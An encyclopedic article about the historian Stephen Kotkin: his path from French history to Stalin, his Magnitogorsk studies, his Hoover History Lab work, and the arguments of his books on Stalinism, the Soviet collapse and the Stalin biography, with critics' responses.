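# Stephen Kotkin: historian of Stalin and commentator on authoritarian power

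## Who is Stephen Kotkin, and how did he come to study Stalin?

Stephen Kotkin (born 1959) is an American historian of Russia and the Soviet Union. He taught at Princeton University for 33 years and in 2022 moved full time to the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University. Historians know him best for *Magnetic Mountain* (1995), a study of one Soviet steel city in the 1930s, and the wider public for his biography of the Soviet dictator Joseph Stalin. Two of its three planned volumes have appeared. He also writes and lectures on present-day Russia and China and on what keeps authoritarian governments in power.

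Kotkin knew no Russian until his third year of graduate school, and he took it up because he wanted to understand how power works. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that Russia's novels, music and art were a "bonus" in *Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024).

### Soviet history in outline

The Bolsheviks, Vladimir Lenin's revolutionary party, took power in Russia in October 1917. They renamed themselves the Communist Party, won a civil war and permitted no rival party, an arrangement historians call a party monopoly. Stalin became the party's general secretary in 1922 and won the power struggle that followed Lenin's death in 1924.

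In 1928 Stalin travelled to western Siberia and told officials that the party would push the peasants into collective farms. By Kotkin's figure, such farms then held about 1 percent of the arable land. The campaign that followed, collectivization, forced peasants across the country to merge their farms into state-controlled ones, and more than five million people died in the resulting famine. In the same years the state built steelworks, dams and new cities. Stalinism is the political, economic and cultural order that came out of these changes.

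The Great Terror of 1936 to 1938 was a wave of mass arrests and executions that reached from generals and senior party officials down to ordinary peasants. Police records list some 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The Soviet Union won the war but lost about 27 million people. By the end, its army occupied much of central and eastern Europe, where communist governments followed. Stalin ruled until he died in March 1953. His successors gave up mass terror but kept the party's monopoly on power. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in March 1985, loosened censorship and began the reforms he called perestroika (restructuring). Communist rule collapsed across eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991.

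### From French history to Stalin

Kotkin received his BA from the University of Rochester in 1981, in English and history according to the Hoover Institution (2022). That year he entered the doctoral programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to study French history. He then switched to the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled much of central Europe until 1918, and learned Czech to study them. He received his MA in 1983.

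Michel Foucault changed Kotkin's direction. Foucault, a French philosopher who had written on prisons, madness and sexuality, held that power and knowledge produce each other, and that power operates through everyday habits as much as through laws and police. He regularly visited Berkeley in the early 1980s. Kotkin had to read Foucault's *Madness and Civilization* for a seminar, could not follow it, and went up to him to ask what particular passages meant. Kotkin went on to coordinate Foucault's lecture course on truth-telling in ancient Greece, and the two often ate together. Over one lunch Foucault said, "Wouldn't it be amazing if somebody applied my theories to Stalinism?"

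By the time Foucault died in the summer of 1984, Kotkin had taken from him an interest in what he calls micropower, such as how neighbours denounce one another or how a man who will never meet Stalin learns to ask himself what Stalin would do. Michel de Certeau, a French scholar of everyday life, continued the conversation with Kotkin and gave him the phrase "the little tactics of the habitat", which became a core idea of Kotkin's dissertation. Kotkin says he never shared Foucault's view of free Western societies as a kind of prison, but he wanted to use Foucault's analytical tools to study a dictatorship.

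Kotkin's account of the lunch is a recollection from forty years later, and it makes the turn look more solitary than it was. In *Foucault in Berkeley and Magnitogorsk*, the historian Andrew Zimmerman (2014) traces the book to a project that Kotkin and several other students began under Foucault's direction in 1983. Zimmerman also doubts that there was a single, general Foucault to apply. At Berkeley, Foucault was experimenting with liberal alternatives to the left-wing theories of his earlier career, and Zimmerman argues that Kotkin took this "California Foucault" to the Urals. If Zimmerman is right, the ideas Kotkin borrowed from Foucault already had a political leaning.

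Kotkin started learning Russian, beginning with the alphabet, when he should have been taking his doctoral examinations. Sergei Kasatkin, an elderly émigré who had left Russia during the civil war, drilled a tiny class for two hours a day, five days a week. Kotkin studied Russian history under Reginald Zelnik and Martin Malia, and finished his PhD in 1988.

### The totalitarian and revisionist schools

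Kotkin entered a field that had long been divided over how to explain the Soviet Union. The totalitarian school, which took shape early in the Cold War, explained it from the top down and treated society mostly as something the state acted upon. In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski defined a totalitarian regime by its official ideology, its single mass party under one leader, its terroristic police, and its monopolies over communications, weapons and the economy. From the 1970s a revisionist school, made up largely of social historians, asked who had supported the regime and what they got in return. Sheila Fitzpatrick argued in 1979 that Stalin's government had gained a base of support by putting large numbers of workers through technical training and into good jobs. J. Arch Getty, in *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985), traced part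 of the terror to conflict between Moscow and unruly provincial party bosses. Critics charged that such accounts understated Stalin's responsibility. The revisionists replied that their opponents knew very little about how Soviet people had lived.

Kotkin's two teachers took different approaches. Zelnik wrote the social history of Russian factory workers, while Malia thought that socialist ideas drove the whole Soviet enterprise and became one of the revisionists' harshest critics. In a note that Zimmerman quotes, Kotkin credits Malia with showing him how central the Enlightenment was to the Russian revolution. Kotkin's work draws on both teachers. He keeps the word "totalitarian" and the emphasis on ideology, but he looks for them in what ordinary people did. He told Conversations with Tyler that totalitarianism is "using your agency to destroy your own agency." By this he means that the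 keen activist who denounces his neighbours wears away the trust between people until everyone, himself included, depends on the state.

### Magnitogorsk and the archives

Kotkin first saw the Soviet Union in 1984, on a language course, while its leader, Konstantin Chernenko, was dying of emphysema. When he went back in the autumn of 1986 to research his dissertation, Gorbachev had been in office for a year and a half. He calls this "a lucky piece of timing" in Princeton University's 2015 profile, *Kotkin crafts comprehensive portrait of Stalin's place in the world*. He does take credit for planning a case study of Magnitogorsk, a steel city in the Ural Mountains that Stalin's regime had itself used as a case study and that the authorities had long kept closed to outsiders.

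He lived there in 1987 and again in 1989, under constant surveillance, in a cottage the Soviets had built under Stalin for American and other foreign engineers. At first the archive let him see only old local newspapers. These were still valuable, because the state did not allow their export and libraries abroad had far from complete runs. He was the only reader in the building. He showed the archivists what he had found about their city, and they eventually began bringing him documents, some without approval. He won over local officials on a walk through the cemetery by telling them about the families whose headstones they passed. The local branch of the KGB, the secret police, worried that he was recruiting agents. This account is Kotkin's own and is not modest (he says the city was "in some ways, conquered by me"), but it explains how a graduate student got access to material that foreigners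 had not seen.

The design of the study came from his first field. The French historians of the Annales school practised "total history", writing about one place's economy, society, culture and politics together, often from court records. Kotkin did the same for Magnitogorsk and also drew on the ideas of Foucault and de Certeau. Merle Fainsod's *Smolensk under Soviet Rule* (1958) had already used provincial party files that the German army captured in 1941, so Kotkin overstates when he describes his own work as the first case study of any Soviet place from archival material. Unlike Fainsod, though, he had free access to the city he studied and spent time with its residents.

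In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers gained much wider access to the archives of the Communist Party, the secret police and Stalin himself. Kotkin began to wonder whether a historian could write about the dictator's whole career from inside the regime. Some of the interrogation records he has since handled carry dried blood and Stalin's signature. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the first volume of his Stalin biography took 11 years and drew on thousands of once-secret documents.

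### Princeton, 1989 to 2022

Kotkin's first Princeton class, a seminar on the history of Soviet Russia, met on 21 September 1989. The Berlin Wall fell seven weeks later. He turned the course into one on "The Soviet Empire" and rewrote it as new documents came out. He also taught modern authoritarianism to undergraduates, and world history since the 1850s to both undergraduates and doctoral students.

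In his fourth year, with his tenure file due at the end of the fifth, Kotkin spent a sabbatical in Japan learning Japanese. Senior colleagues asked whether he was out of his mind. He came home with a finished book manuscript, won tenure, and eventually spent two and a half years in Japan in all. East Asia has remained part of his work. He thinks historians of the early Cold War have given too much weight to Poland and Berlin and too little to China, Korea, Japan and Indochina.

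He also held several administrative posts at the university. The Hoover Institution lists him as director of Russian and Eurasian studies from 1996 to 2009, vice dean of the school of public and international affairs from 2011 to 2013, and director of the Institute of International and Regional Studies in 2013–14 and from 2016 to 2022. He founded a Global History Initiative in 2008 and was the first director of a programme in the history and practice of diplomacy. He chaired the editorial board of Princeton University Press and reviewed business books for the *New York Times*.

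Kotkin required students to choose their own topics. "It's about them", he told Princeton University. He urged them to start writing as soon as they had some good material, as he does, before finishing their research, so that they wouldn't face a blank screen each morning. One undergraduate, April Jeon, panicked over a thesis on North Korean foreign policy because outsiders can't see how the regime makes decisions. He told her that she could admit what she could not know, make an educated inference, and work around the gap. *Stephen Kotkin*, from the Moscow university HSE, lists Princeton prizes for distinguished teaching in 1994 and for mentoring graduate students in 2010.

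### Hoover and the History Lab

Kotkin had held fellowships at Hoover since 2010. On 1 September 2022 he became a full-time senior fellow there and a senior fellow at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, where he belongs to the Asia-Pacific research centre. Princeton made him professor emeritus. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stephen Kotkin*, he also advises two financial firms on geopolitical risk and has taken part in events of the National Intelligence Council, the American intelligence agencies' centre for long-range analysis.

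His main job at Hoover is directing the Hoover History Lab, which he started in the 2022–23 academic year. The Hoover Institution contends that academic history departments do not meet the demand for policy-relevant history. It modelled the Lab on a science laboratory, with principal investigators, research fellows and students who each run their own projects. The Hoover Institution's *Organizational Structure* lists nearly four dozen members, including more than 30 fellows and about 10 students. Niall Ferguson leads a group on applied history, Victor Davis Hanson leads one on military history, and the former diplomat Philip Zelikow leads a series of workshops on security decisions. The fellows include Frank Dikötter, a historian of Mao's China, and Norman Naimark, a historian of Soviet mass killing. Much of the Lab's audience works in government or finance. The Hoover Institution's *Our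 Impact* describes events for analysts from the CIA and the Defense Department, and for the chief investment officers of very large funds.

The output so far consists of policy briefs, articles, books and some archival work. In 2026 Ferguson's group announced a transcription of President Nixon's White House tapes. In November 2026 the Hoover Institution published *History's Dead-Hand Grip*, eight essays on the use and misuse of history in statecraft, which Joseph Ledford and Daniel Sargent assembled with Kotkin. Ledford and Sargent had proposed a conference on the same theme to Kotkin, who also wrote about it in *Junk History* (2026), an essay for Hoover's online magazine, Freedom Frequency.

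Kotkin uses the term "junk history" for history that everyone "knows" but that has little basis in fact, and it does harm when policymakers reason from it. His example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a fortified border region of Czechoslovakia. Politicians have since cited Munich as proof that compromise invites aggression. Kotkin points out that the main alternative was an alliance with Stalin. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, feared that victory alongside Stalin would leave communists in the heart of Europe, and it did. Kotkin still faults Chamberlain for negotiating without rearming fast enough to be taken seriously, but he objects to the use of Munich as a slogan, as when General Curtis LeMay invoked it in 1962 to press President Kennedy to bomb Cuba. The warning applies to some extent to the Lab itself, which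 supplies officials with lessons from the past.

Kotkin still teaches at Stanford, where he and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state who directs Hoover, have taught a course called "Global Futures: History, Statecraft, Systems" every winter since 2022–23. The course covers geopolitics, institutions, technology and the nature of power, and Stanford University's *Stephen Kotkin* lists it again for winter 2026–27.

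### The main books

- *Steeltown, USSR* (1991) follows Magnitogorsk and its residents through the Gorbachev years.
- *Magnetic Mountain* (1995) goes back to the same city in the 1930s and describes Stalinism as people lived it at street level.
- *Armageddon Averted* (2001, revised 2008) is a short account of the Soviet collapse and its aftermath, from 1970 to 2000.
- *Uncivil Society* (2009), with a contribution by the historian Jan Gross, explains the revolutions of 1989 through the failure of the communist establishments themselves.
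- *Stalin: Paradoxes of Power* (2014), a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize, runs from Stalin's birth in 1878 to the decision of 1928 to collectivize.
- *Stalin: Waiting for Hitler* (2017) covers collectivization, the Great Terror and the pact with Nazi Germany, and stops in 1941.

The third Stalin volume, *Totalitarian Superpower*, will cover the Second World War, the early Cold War and Stalin's legacy. By November 2024 Kotkin had written the half on the war and expected to need several more years for the rest.

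## What do his books on Stalinist society and the Soviet collapse argue?

Before he wrote about Stalin's life, Kotkin examined why so many people took part in Stalinism and the related question of why, half a century later, the officials who had inherited the system did so little to save it. He worked out his answer to the first question in Magnitogorsk, where much of his answer to the second also began.

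### A steel city as a civilization

In early 1929 Magnitogorsk was a hill of iron ore on the steppe with hardly anyone living beside it. Stalin's planners wanted to build a steelworks there to match the American plant at Gary, Indiana, with a model socialist city next to it. The Cleveland firm of McKee helped to design the works, and the German architect Ernst May planned housing. Within about three years some 200,000 people had arrived. The empty site makes Magnitogorsk a good test case because the Bolsheviks could build what they understood socialism to be, whereas in Moscow or Leningrad they had to fit their plans around old streets and habits. But Kotkin's findings from such a site generalize only so far, since most Soviet citizens in the 1930s still lived in villages.

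Kotkin divides *Magnetic Mountain* between what he calls the grand strategies of the state and the residents' "little tactics of the habitat". The strategies went wrong almost at once. Most newcomers lived in filthy, crowded barracks, and many left. Managers shifted blame and falsified their accounts. Bosses lived in comfortable houses in an enclave called Berezka, although the city was meant to abolish privilege. Boston University's *Magnetic Mountain* (2013), a set of course notes on the book, highlights a pattern of consistent official policy and chaotic results.

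Kotkin nonetheless calls the outcome a civilization. In *Stalinism as a Civilization*, a 2004 review of Kotkin's work, the political scientist Astrid Hedin explains that Stalinism had its own language, customs, institutions and account of world history, as well as something like its own religion, and that it claimed to be a more advanced form of modern life than capitalism. Kotkin traces the ambition to the Enlightenment belief that reason can put society in order. The Bolsheviks set out to use the state to end the class divisions that industry had created in the nineteenth century. They defined socialism largely as the opposite of capitalism, with planning in place of markets and collective effort in place of private gain. During the Great Depression, when millions in the West were out of work, that contrast persuaded even people who could clearly see what was wrong with the barracks they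 lived in.

His teacher Martin Malia thought Marxism had doomed the Soviet project to terror from the start. Kotkin thinks Marxism became powerful only when it merged with older Russian ambitions to catch up with the great powers and with popular demands for welfare, and when millions of people used it in their daily lives.

Kotkin devotes the long last chapter to the Great Terror, comparing the party to a church running an inquisition, with confessions, rituals of self-criticism and hunts for hidden heretics. He accepts that Stalin and his circle were crucial in launching the Terror, but argues that it was possible partly because ordinary citizens joined in. Hedin finds him less convincing on the power struggles among lower officials, because Kotkin didn't have the archives he needed.

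### Speaking Bolshevik

"Speaking Bolshevik" is Kotkin's term for using the regime's official language in daily life to get by and to belong. To show how it worked, he prints a letter sent shortly before the party congress of January 1934. It went out under the name of Anna Kovaleva, the wife of the best locomotive driver on the steelworks' internal railway, to Marfa Gudzia, the wife of the worst.

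Kovaleva writes that her husband is a shock worker, a worker who beats his output targets. He saves fuel, trains other men and gets his name in the newspaper. As a result, the couple don't queue at the shop. They have moved into the shock workers' building, where they will get an apartment with rugs, a gramophone and a radio, and they will soon receive double rations. Marfa Gudzia's husband drives a dirty engine that keeps breaking down, and the other drivers laugh at him. Kovaleva urges Marfa to teach him Stalin's saying that work is a matter of honour, glory, valour and heroism. She warns that he will lose his job and his supplies if he doesn't improve, and offers her own husband's help.

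She may have believed every word of this, enjoyed lecturing a neighbour, or signed something an organiser had drafted. In each case the letter would read the same and affect the two households in the same way. A man's work record decided his housing and food, and people could discuss that record publicly only in the regime's terms. Kotkin argues that people did not have to believe, but had to "participate as if one believed". He regards the resulting identities, such as shock worker or laggard, as unavoidable, and as neither true nor false.

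The same uncertainty applies to one of the book's photographs, which shows workers in the open-hearth shop raising their hands to approve a death sentence. Hedin thinks a few look afraid and most look confident. We can't tell from a photograph what they felt, and any worker with doubts had strong reason to hide them.

Kotkin thought some of this was sincere. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he describes life under Stalin as "a split existence: sometimes in one truth, sometimes in the other". People knew what they saw in the shops and on the site. They also needed the official truth to know what was permitted, and it gave them, he writes, "a way to transcend the pettiness of daily life". Censorship left them little with which to form a rival view. Kotkin differs here from both older schools because he does not attribute the regime's stability to fear alone or to the material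 interests of those who rose under it.

### What did they believe?

Revisionist reviewers made opposite complaints. Lynne Viola thought that Kotkin and his followers owed more to the social historians of the 1980s than they admitted. Gábor Rittersporn thought Kotkin was reviving the old totalitarian thesis by treating Bolshevik designs as shaping everything and overlooking popular resistance.

The criticism that changed the field came from Igal Halfin and Jochen Hellbeck (1996), two younger historians who had attended a seminar Kotkin led at Columbia University in 1991. In *Rethinking the Stalinist Subject*, they argued that he had not taken his analysis far enough. They objected that putting the state in one half of the book and the people in the other made citizens seem merely to react to ideology from outside. In their view, Kotkin had left out the work many Soviet people were doing to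 remake their own souls.

Hellbeck later found evidence in diaries, including that of Stepan Podlubnyi, a Ukrainian peasant's son. The authorities had deported his father as a "kulak", their label for a supposedly rich and exploiting peasant. In Moscow, the boy hid his origins and tried to turn himself into a Soviet worker. He succeeded so well that the secret police recruited him to inform on hidden class enemies. After they arrested his mother in 1937, he called Stalin "our Russian Nero". Hellbeck shows that he still judged himself by the standards of the regime he now despised, and reproached himself for a weak will and a useless life.

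This is hard to explain as performance, because Podlubnyi wrote it for himself and it did him no good. It shows that official language could shape a person's inner life more deeply than *Magnetic Mountain* demonstrates, but not how often that happened, since people who keep diaries to improve themselves are unusual. Podlubnyi also recorded feeling like a fraud, split between his thoughts and his conduct, which is close to what Kotkin had described.

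Kotkin had raised the question in 1995 but left it open because he lacked sources, especially secret police files. In 2002 he reaffirmed the importance of belief and identity and the value of autobiographies as evidence. Halfin, meanwhile, moved towards Kotkin's original caution, suggesting that historians who ask whether a confession was sincere are repeating the interrogator's question.

The "California Foucault" that Zimmerman finds in the book raises a different difficulty. If the method carries a liberal suspicion of the state, a historian who uses it to study a planned city will tend to see the state as overreaching and to find freedom in whatever escapes it. Zimmerman recommends Johanna Bockman's work for an account of socialism that does not start by opposing market to state. But Kotkin also insists that Soviet welfare and population policies belonged with those of other interwar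 European states, including France, and a simple defender of the liberal West would be unlikely to argue that.

Anna Krylova (2014), in *Soviet Modernity*, makes a more basic criticism. She argues that Kotkin inherited from the totalitarian school a list of fixed Bolshevik ideas, chiefly hostility to markets and to individualism, and then treated Soviet culture as if it kept its 1930s form until the end. She thinks it began to change by the middle of that decade, as industry produced an urban, professional middle class. The Bolsheviks had wanted people to merge their personal interests with the collective. Newer Soviet writers discussed individuality openly and asked how a person might connect private goals with the common good, which assumes that the two are separate. If she is right, "speaking Bolshevik" describes the 1930s much better than the 1970s, yet Kotkin's explanation of the Soviet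 collapse depends on little having changed in between.

### The same city under Gorbachev

His evidence for that idea came first from the steelworks, in the companion study *Steeltown, USSR*. Kotkin published some of its material in an essay, *Perestroika in the Soviet Rustbelt* (1991). The plant had doubled in size after the war by copying its own 1930s design. By the early 1970s it had used up the ore it was built there to use. More than half of its basic equipment had been running for over thirty years. It made 16 million tons of steel a year, about as much as Canada, with more than 60,000 workers, while the Gary works made eight million tons with 7,000. This was roughly 270 tons a worker, compared with more than 1,100 at Gary. Kotkin warns against blaming the whole gap on low productivity. The plant had to make its own tools and spare parts because the supply system was unreliable, and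 it kept extra workers for the rush to meet targets at the end of each period.

Much of the steel was of poor quality. Some of it went into defective machines that were then used to make more steel. Nobody could easily close the plant, because tens of thousands of people depended on it and it stood for the revolution's achievements. Market reform might well have forced it to close.

A skilled worker who talked to Kotkin at home had waited eighteen years for his apartment. Management, the trade union and the party still handed out everything from coats to holidays, so everyone had something to lose, and the steelworkers did not strike when miners elsewhere did in 1989. The worker explained why he kept quiet by saying, "No one makes a move until we see where the power lies." He dismissed the official worker-heroes as "a lie, a fiction" and said Marxism-Leninism could be read right side up or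 upside down, whichever suited. The system of rewards was recognisably the same as when Anna Kovaleva wrote her letter fifty-odd years earlier, but this man at least no longer saw any truth in it.

### Why the Soviet Union fell

*Armageddon Averted* covers the whole country rather than one plant. Kotkin begins in the 1970s, when Western countries closed many of their old steelworks and coal mines, causing great social hardship. The Soviet Union had the world's largest collection of such industry and kept it open. Oil let it put off the problem. New Siberian fields came into production as world prices jumped in 1973, and from 1973 to 1985 energy brought in about 80 percent of the country's hard currency, which paid for imported grain and machinery and helped sustain the military and Soviet allies. In 1986 the oil price fell by more than half.

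Kotkin doesn't think this brought the country down. In 1985 it had full employment, a modest foreign debt, and an army and police that obeyed orders. It was falling behind, but it could have continued that way for years. He looks to its leaders' beliefs to explain why it fell when it did.

Gorbachev belonged to a generation that had been young in 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes. They concluded that Stalin had spoiled socialism and that a humane version could still be recovered. So Gorbachev relaxed censorship, expecting people to rally to socialism. Instead, newspapers reported the crimes of the past and the prosperity of the West, and these reports destroyed the regime's legitimacy, the belief among its subjects and officials that it had a right to rule. His economic measures weakened central planning without creating a market.

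The last step in the argument is that Gorbachev, trying to save socialism, removed the one structure that made the Soviet Union a single state. The Union was formally a federation of fifteen republics, each with a constitutional right to leave, but a centralised party held it together, with officials who shadowed every ministry and every republic. Gorbachev suspected party conservatives of plotting against his reforms, and in 1988 he broke up the Secretariat, the office through which the party ran the country. Competitive elections then gave the republics' parliaments an authority of their own, and Boris Yeltsin used the Russian parliament's authority to challenge the central government.

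Kotkin's account of a collapse that nobody planned is persuasive and explains the timing better than economic decline can, but it gives less weight to people outside the leadership. Mark Beissinger's *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) traces how protest in one republic encouraged protest in the next, until independence, which had seemed absurd in 1987, looked inevitable in 1991. Gorbachev's reforms opened the way for those movements, but the movements were more than a by-product of the reforms. Krylova's objection applies to the first step of Kotkin's argument, which contrasts a Soviet Union stuck in the 1930s with a West that remade itself at least twice, first through the welfare state and then through the move away from mass production. That contrast fits the blast furnaces of Magnitogorsk better than it fits a society that had become far more urban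 and educated by the 1970s.

Kotkin continues his account to 2000 because he thinks the Soviet collapse continued after the union ended in December 1991. Russia kept the obsolete factories and the officials who had run them. Managers and bureaucrats stripped the assets they controlled. Reformers in Moscow announced liberal policies but lacked courts, banks or a civil service able to carry them out. On this view, the misery of the 1990s was mostly inherited, and Western economic advice neither caused it nor could have cured it. Peter Reddaway and Dmitri Glinski, in *The Tragedy of Russia's Reforms* (2001), put far more blame on the Yeltsin government's decisions. Kotkin's long view is a useful corrective to accounts that begin in 1992, though it can make later decisions seem unimportant.

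The title of *Armageddon Averted* refers to what Kotkin finds hardest to explain, which is why the Soviet elite, with a vast army, a loyal secret police and tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, let its state go almost without a fight. Yugoslavia, with far fewer weapons, broke up in years of war. People were also killed in the Caucasus, in Tajikistan and above all in Chechnya, but the killing was far smaller in scale than the Soviet arsenal made possible. Kotkin gives much of the credit to Gorbachev, whose idea of socialism ruled out saving it by massacre. The men who tried to seize power in August 1991 lost their nerve and did not storm the Russian parliament. Many other officials found the collapse easier to accept because they could keep their posts in a newly independent republic or take a share of state property.

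### Eastern Europe in 1989

*Uncivil Society* applies the same interest in ruling elites to the communist states further west. Kotkin argues that outside Poland there was very little civil society, the independent groups and movements that stood up to the state, although the usual account of 1989 gives it the leading part. He focuses instead on what he calls "uncivil society", the communist establishment of party officials, police, managers and propagandists. This establishment gave way in 1989 even though it had the organisation, the buildings and the guns.

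Debt is a large part of his explanation. In the 1970s the communist governments borrowed from Western banks to buy machinery and consumer goods, and planned to repay the loans by exporting what the machinery made. Western customers didn't want most of it, so the governments borrowed again to pay what they already owed. Kotkin likens this to a Ponzi scheme. Poland's hard-currency debt rose from about $1 billion at the start of the 1970s to around $40 billion in 1989. East Germany's new leader, Egon Krenz, told Gorbachev on 1 November 1989 that his country owed $26.5 billion, and his planners calculated that they would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 percent just to stop the debt from growing. East Germany's leaders believed the planners' debt figure and acted on it, but it left out hidden reserves. West Germany's central bank later put the net debt at well under half that amount.

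Debt harmed Romania in a different way, through the effort to repay it. The country owed about $10 billion in the early 1980s, and Nicolae Ceaușescu exported food and fuel to pay it off while his own people went cold and hungry. He had cleared the debt by the spring of 1989 but still fell that December.

Debt weakened these regimes but did not determine exactly when they fell. Kotkin explains the timing with the idea of a political bank run. A bank can survive for years without enough cash to repay all its depositors, provided they don't all ask at once. A dictatorship likewise can't punish everyone, and it depends on most people obeying because they expect others to obey. Once enough people see neighbours disobey and come home unharmed, each has less reason to hold back, and officials and policemen begin to look after themselves. The economist Timur Kuran had described this mechanism in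 *Now Out of Never* (1991), and Steven Solnick had used the image of a bank run in *Stealing the State* (1998) for Soviet officials grabbing assets. Kotkin's earlier work helps explain why such runs surprise everybody, including the police. When people must act as if they believe, no one can tell how many do.

East Germany fits the model best. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Others began marching in Leipzig after Monday church prayers. New Forum, the best-known opposition group, was a few weeks old and did not direct them. On 9 October about 70,000 people came out, the security forces stood aside, and the crowds grew every week until the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Romania, where Ceaușescu's police had left almost no dissidents free, protest began in Timișoara over the eviction of a Hungarian pastor.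 Days later, a crowd that had been assembled in Bucharest to cheer Ceaușescu jeered him instead, and the army changed sides. More than a thousand people died, and former communist officials took over.

Historians of the opposition answer that crowds learn how to behave from others. Padraic Kenney's *A Carnival of Revolution* (2002) follows the small peace, environmental and student groups that staged protests and street pranks across central Europe in the later 1980s and carried ideas between countries. They had few members, but they showed that people could defy the police and get away with it, which is the information that matters in a bank run. Kotkin's choice of countries also helps his case. In Hungary, opposition groups negotiated the terms of free elections. In Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and other veterans of Charter 77, a human rights movement with fewer than 2,000 signatories,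 had an organisation ready within two days of the police attack on students that set off the revolution.

Kotkin acknowledges that Poland is an exception. The trade union Solidarity had almost ten million members at its peak, the Catholic Church sheltered it, and it survived martial law underground. Even here, he stresses the establishment's bankruptcy. The 1988 strikes that pushed the government into talks came largely from younger workers whom Solidarity's leaders did not control, and the party agreed to partly free elections because it expected to stay in power. In June 1989, Solidarity won every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate.

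Calling Poland an exception answers the objection only for Poland, not for the rest of the region, because Poland went first. By the time the Leipzig crowds became large, Warsaw had a non-communist prime minister and Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks. East Germans could draw conclusions from that, and the people who had tested whether Moscow would intervene belonged to the largest organised opposition in the communist world.

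## What does the Stalin biography argue, and how have historians judged it?

Stalin is a distant figure in Kotkin's books on Magnitogorsk and the Soviet collapse. The biography puts him at the centre, although he is a minor character for much of the first volume. Kotkin says he is telling "the story of Russia's power in the world and Stalin's power in Russia", as quoted in the Deccan Herald's review. His contract was for one book, but the project has grown to three, with a planned length of about 1.5 million words.

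In *The Leader and the System*, the Georgetown historian Michael David-Fox (2016) describes the 2014 volume, *Paradoxes of Power*, as three books in one: a life of Stalin, a history of the Russian and Soviet states, and an account of great-power rivalry. Kotkin needs all three because he does not think a life story can explain how one man came to hold the power of life and death over more than 200 million people. He writes that such power "cannot be discovered" in the biography of a young Georgian (quoted in Austin Hoover's 2025 reading notes, *Stalin*).

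### Modernization as a contest between states

Kotkin thinks governments modernize because they fear other governments, whereas sociologists have often described modernization as a transition that societies go through as they grow richer and move to cities. In a public conversation, Open Society Foundations' *Stalin/Putin* (2015), he argued that if a state lacks its rival's steel, warships, engineers, trained officer corps and popular participation in politics, a stronger state will sooner or later come and tell it how to live.

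By this standard tsarist Russia kept up fairly well in industry and arms but failed in politics. Kotkin gives a chapter to Pyotr Stolypin, prime minister from 1906 to 1911, who tried to turn peasants in village communes into independent farmers. Kotkin considers the reform a great economic success. But the autocracy never developed a working parliament that could have given Stolypin a political base, and it left most of the population, who longed for social justice, to the socialists. When Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, he was taking up Stolypin's problem of how a peasant country could compete with industrial powers.

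David-Fox finds Kotkin's account of the contest too Darwinian. It reminds him of Stalin's warning in 1931 that the country was fifty to a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. He points out that countries adapt what they borrow, and that experts and scientists do much of the borrowing. He also asks why governments would copy mass culture, which Kotkin counts among the marks of a modern power, when many of their elites despised it. Kotkin's theory explains the pressure on Soviet leaders better than their choices. Kotkin accepts this, and says he does not see how geopolitics and institutions alone could have produced collectivization.

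### A convinced Marxist

Kotkin disputes historians' two usual explanations of collectivization. He argues that it made no net contribution to industrialization and led to the loss of more than half the country's livestock, whereas some historians had thought it a terrible necessity for industrializing a peasant country. He also argues that it endangered Stalin's dictatorship. Other historians had seen it as a move in the struggle for power, which allowed Stalin to break with Nikolai Bukharin, his last important ally and the party's leading defender of concessions to the peasants.

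Kotkin's own explanation starts from what he calls the most important fact in the formerly secret documents, that the Bolsheviks spoke in private as they did in public. In closed meetings they still argued about kulaks, the so-called rich peasants. Anne Applebaum, the journalist and historian of communism, accepted this in her 2014 review for *The Atlantic*. The John Locke Foundation quotes her as writing of Stalin that "more often than not, he did exactly what he said he would do."

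Ronald Grigor Suny, a historian of Georgia and the Soviet Union at the University of Michigan, was less satisfied. In a 2014 *Washington Post* review, he objected that Kotkin reduces the party's debates to personal quarrels and uses "socialism" to mean only the anti-capitalism practised under Stalin. David-Fox adds that Kotkin gives ideology great weight as a cause but does little research on Stalin's work as an ideologist. These complaints matter because Bukharin was also a Marxist and talked about kulaks in the same terms as Stalin, so their shared ideology can explain why no leading Bolshevik was comfortable with private farming but not why Stalin was prepared to abolish it by force.

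Kotkin thinks politics formed Stalin's character. In a sentence quoted in The American Scholar's *Persecution Complex*, he writes that Stalin's marked personal traits "emerged as a result of politics." He rejects the familiar story that a father's beatings and an oppressive seminary made Stalin a killer. The young Stalin was a star pupil who sang in the choir and could have expected a respectable career. He gave it up for nearly seventeen years of hiding, prison and Siberian exile, during which his only legal job was recording the temperature at the Tiflis observatory. Kotkin takes this as evidence that Stalin was sincere.

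Stalin became general secretary in April 1922, which gave him control over party appointments. Lenin had his first major stroke the following month. Kotkin portrays Stalin as a hard worker who remembered the names and histories of minor officials, though Leon Trotsky, the organiser of the Red Army and Stalin's chief rival, thought him a mediocrity. Within a year of his appointment, Stalin was close to supreme power, but a document had appeared calling for his removal. Kotkin sees the same combination of power and fear in the Soviet state, whose leaders believed that history was on their side and that capitalist enemies surrounded them. He calls this "structural paranoia". David-Fox considers the link between Stalin's insecurity and the regime's to be the volume's major contribution.

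### If Stalin had died

Kotkin closes the volume by imagining that Stalin had died before he could collectivize. The historian E. H. Carr had presented Stalin as a supreme example of circumstances making the man. Kotkin thinks this entirely wrong, and puts the chance of forced, wholesale collectivization without Stalin at close to zero. The likely successors would have kept some version of the New Economic Policy, under which peasants had farmed for themselves and sold their grain since 1921. Several would have used force to get grain in a bad year, but Kotkin doubts any of them would have pressed on through peasant revolt, the slaughter of livestock and mass famine.

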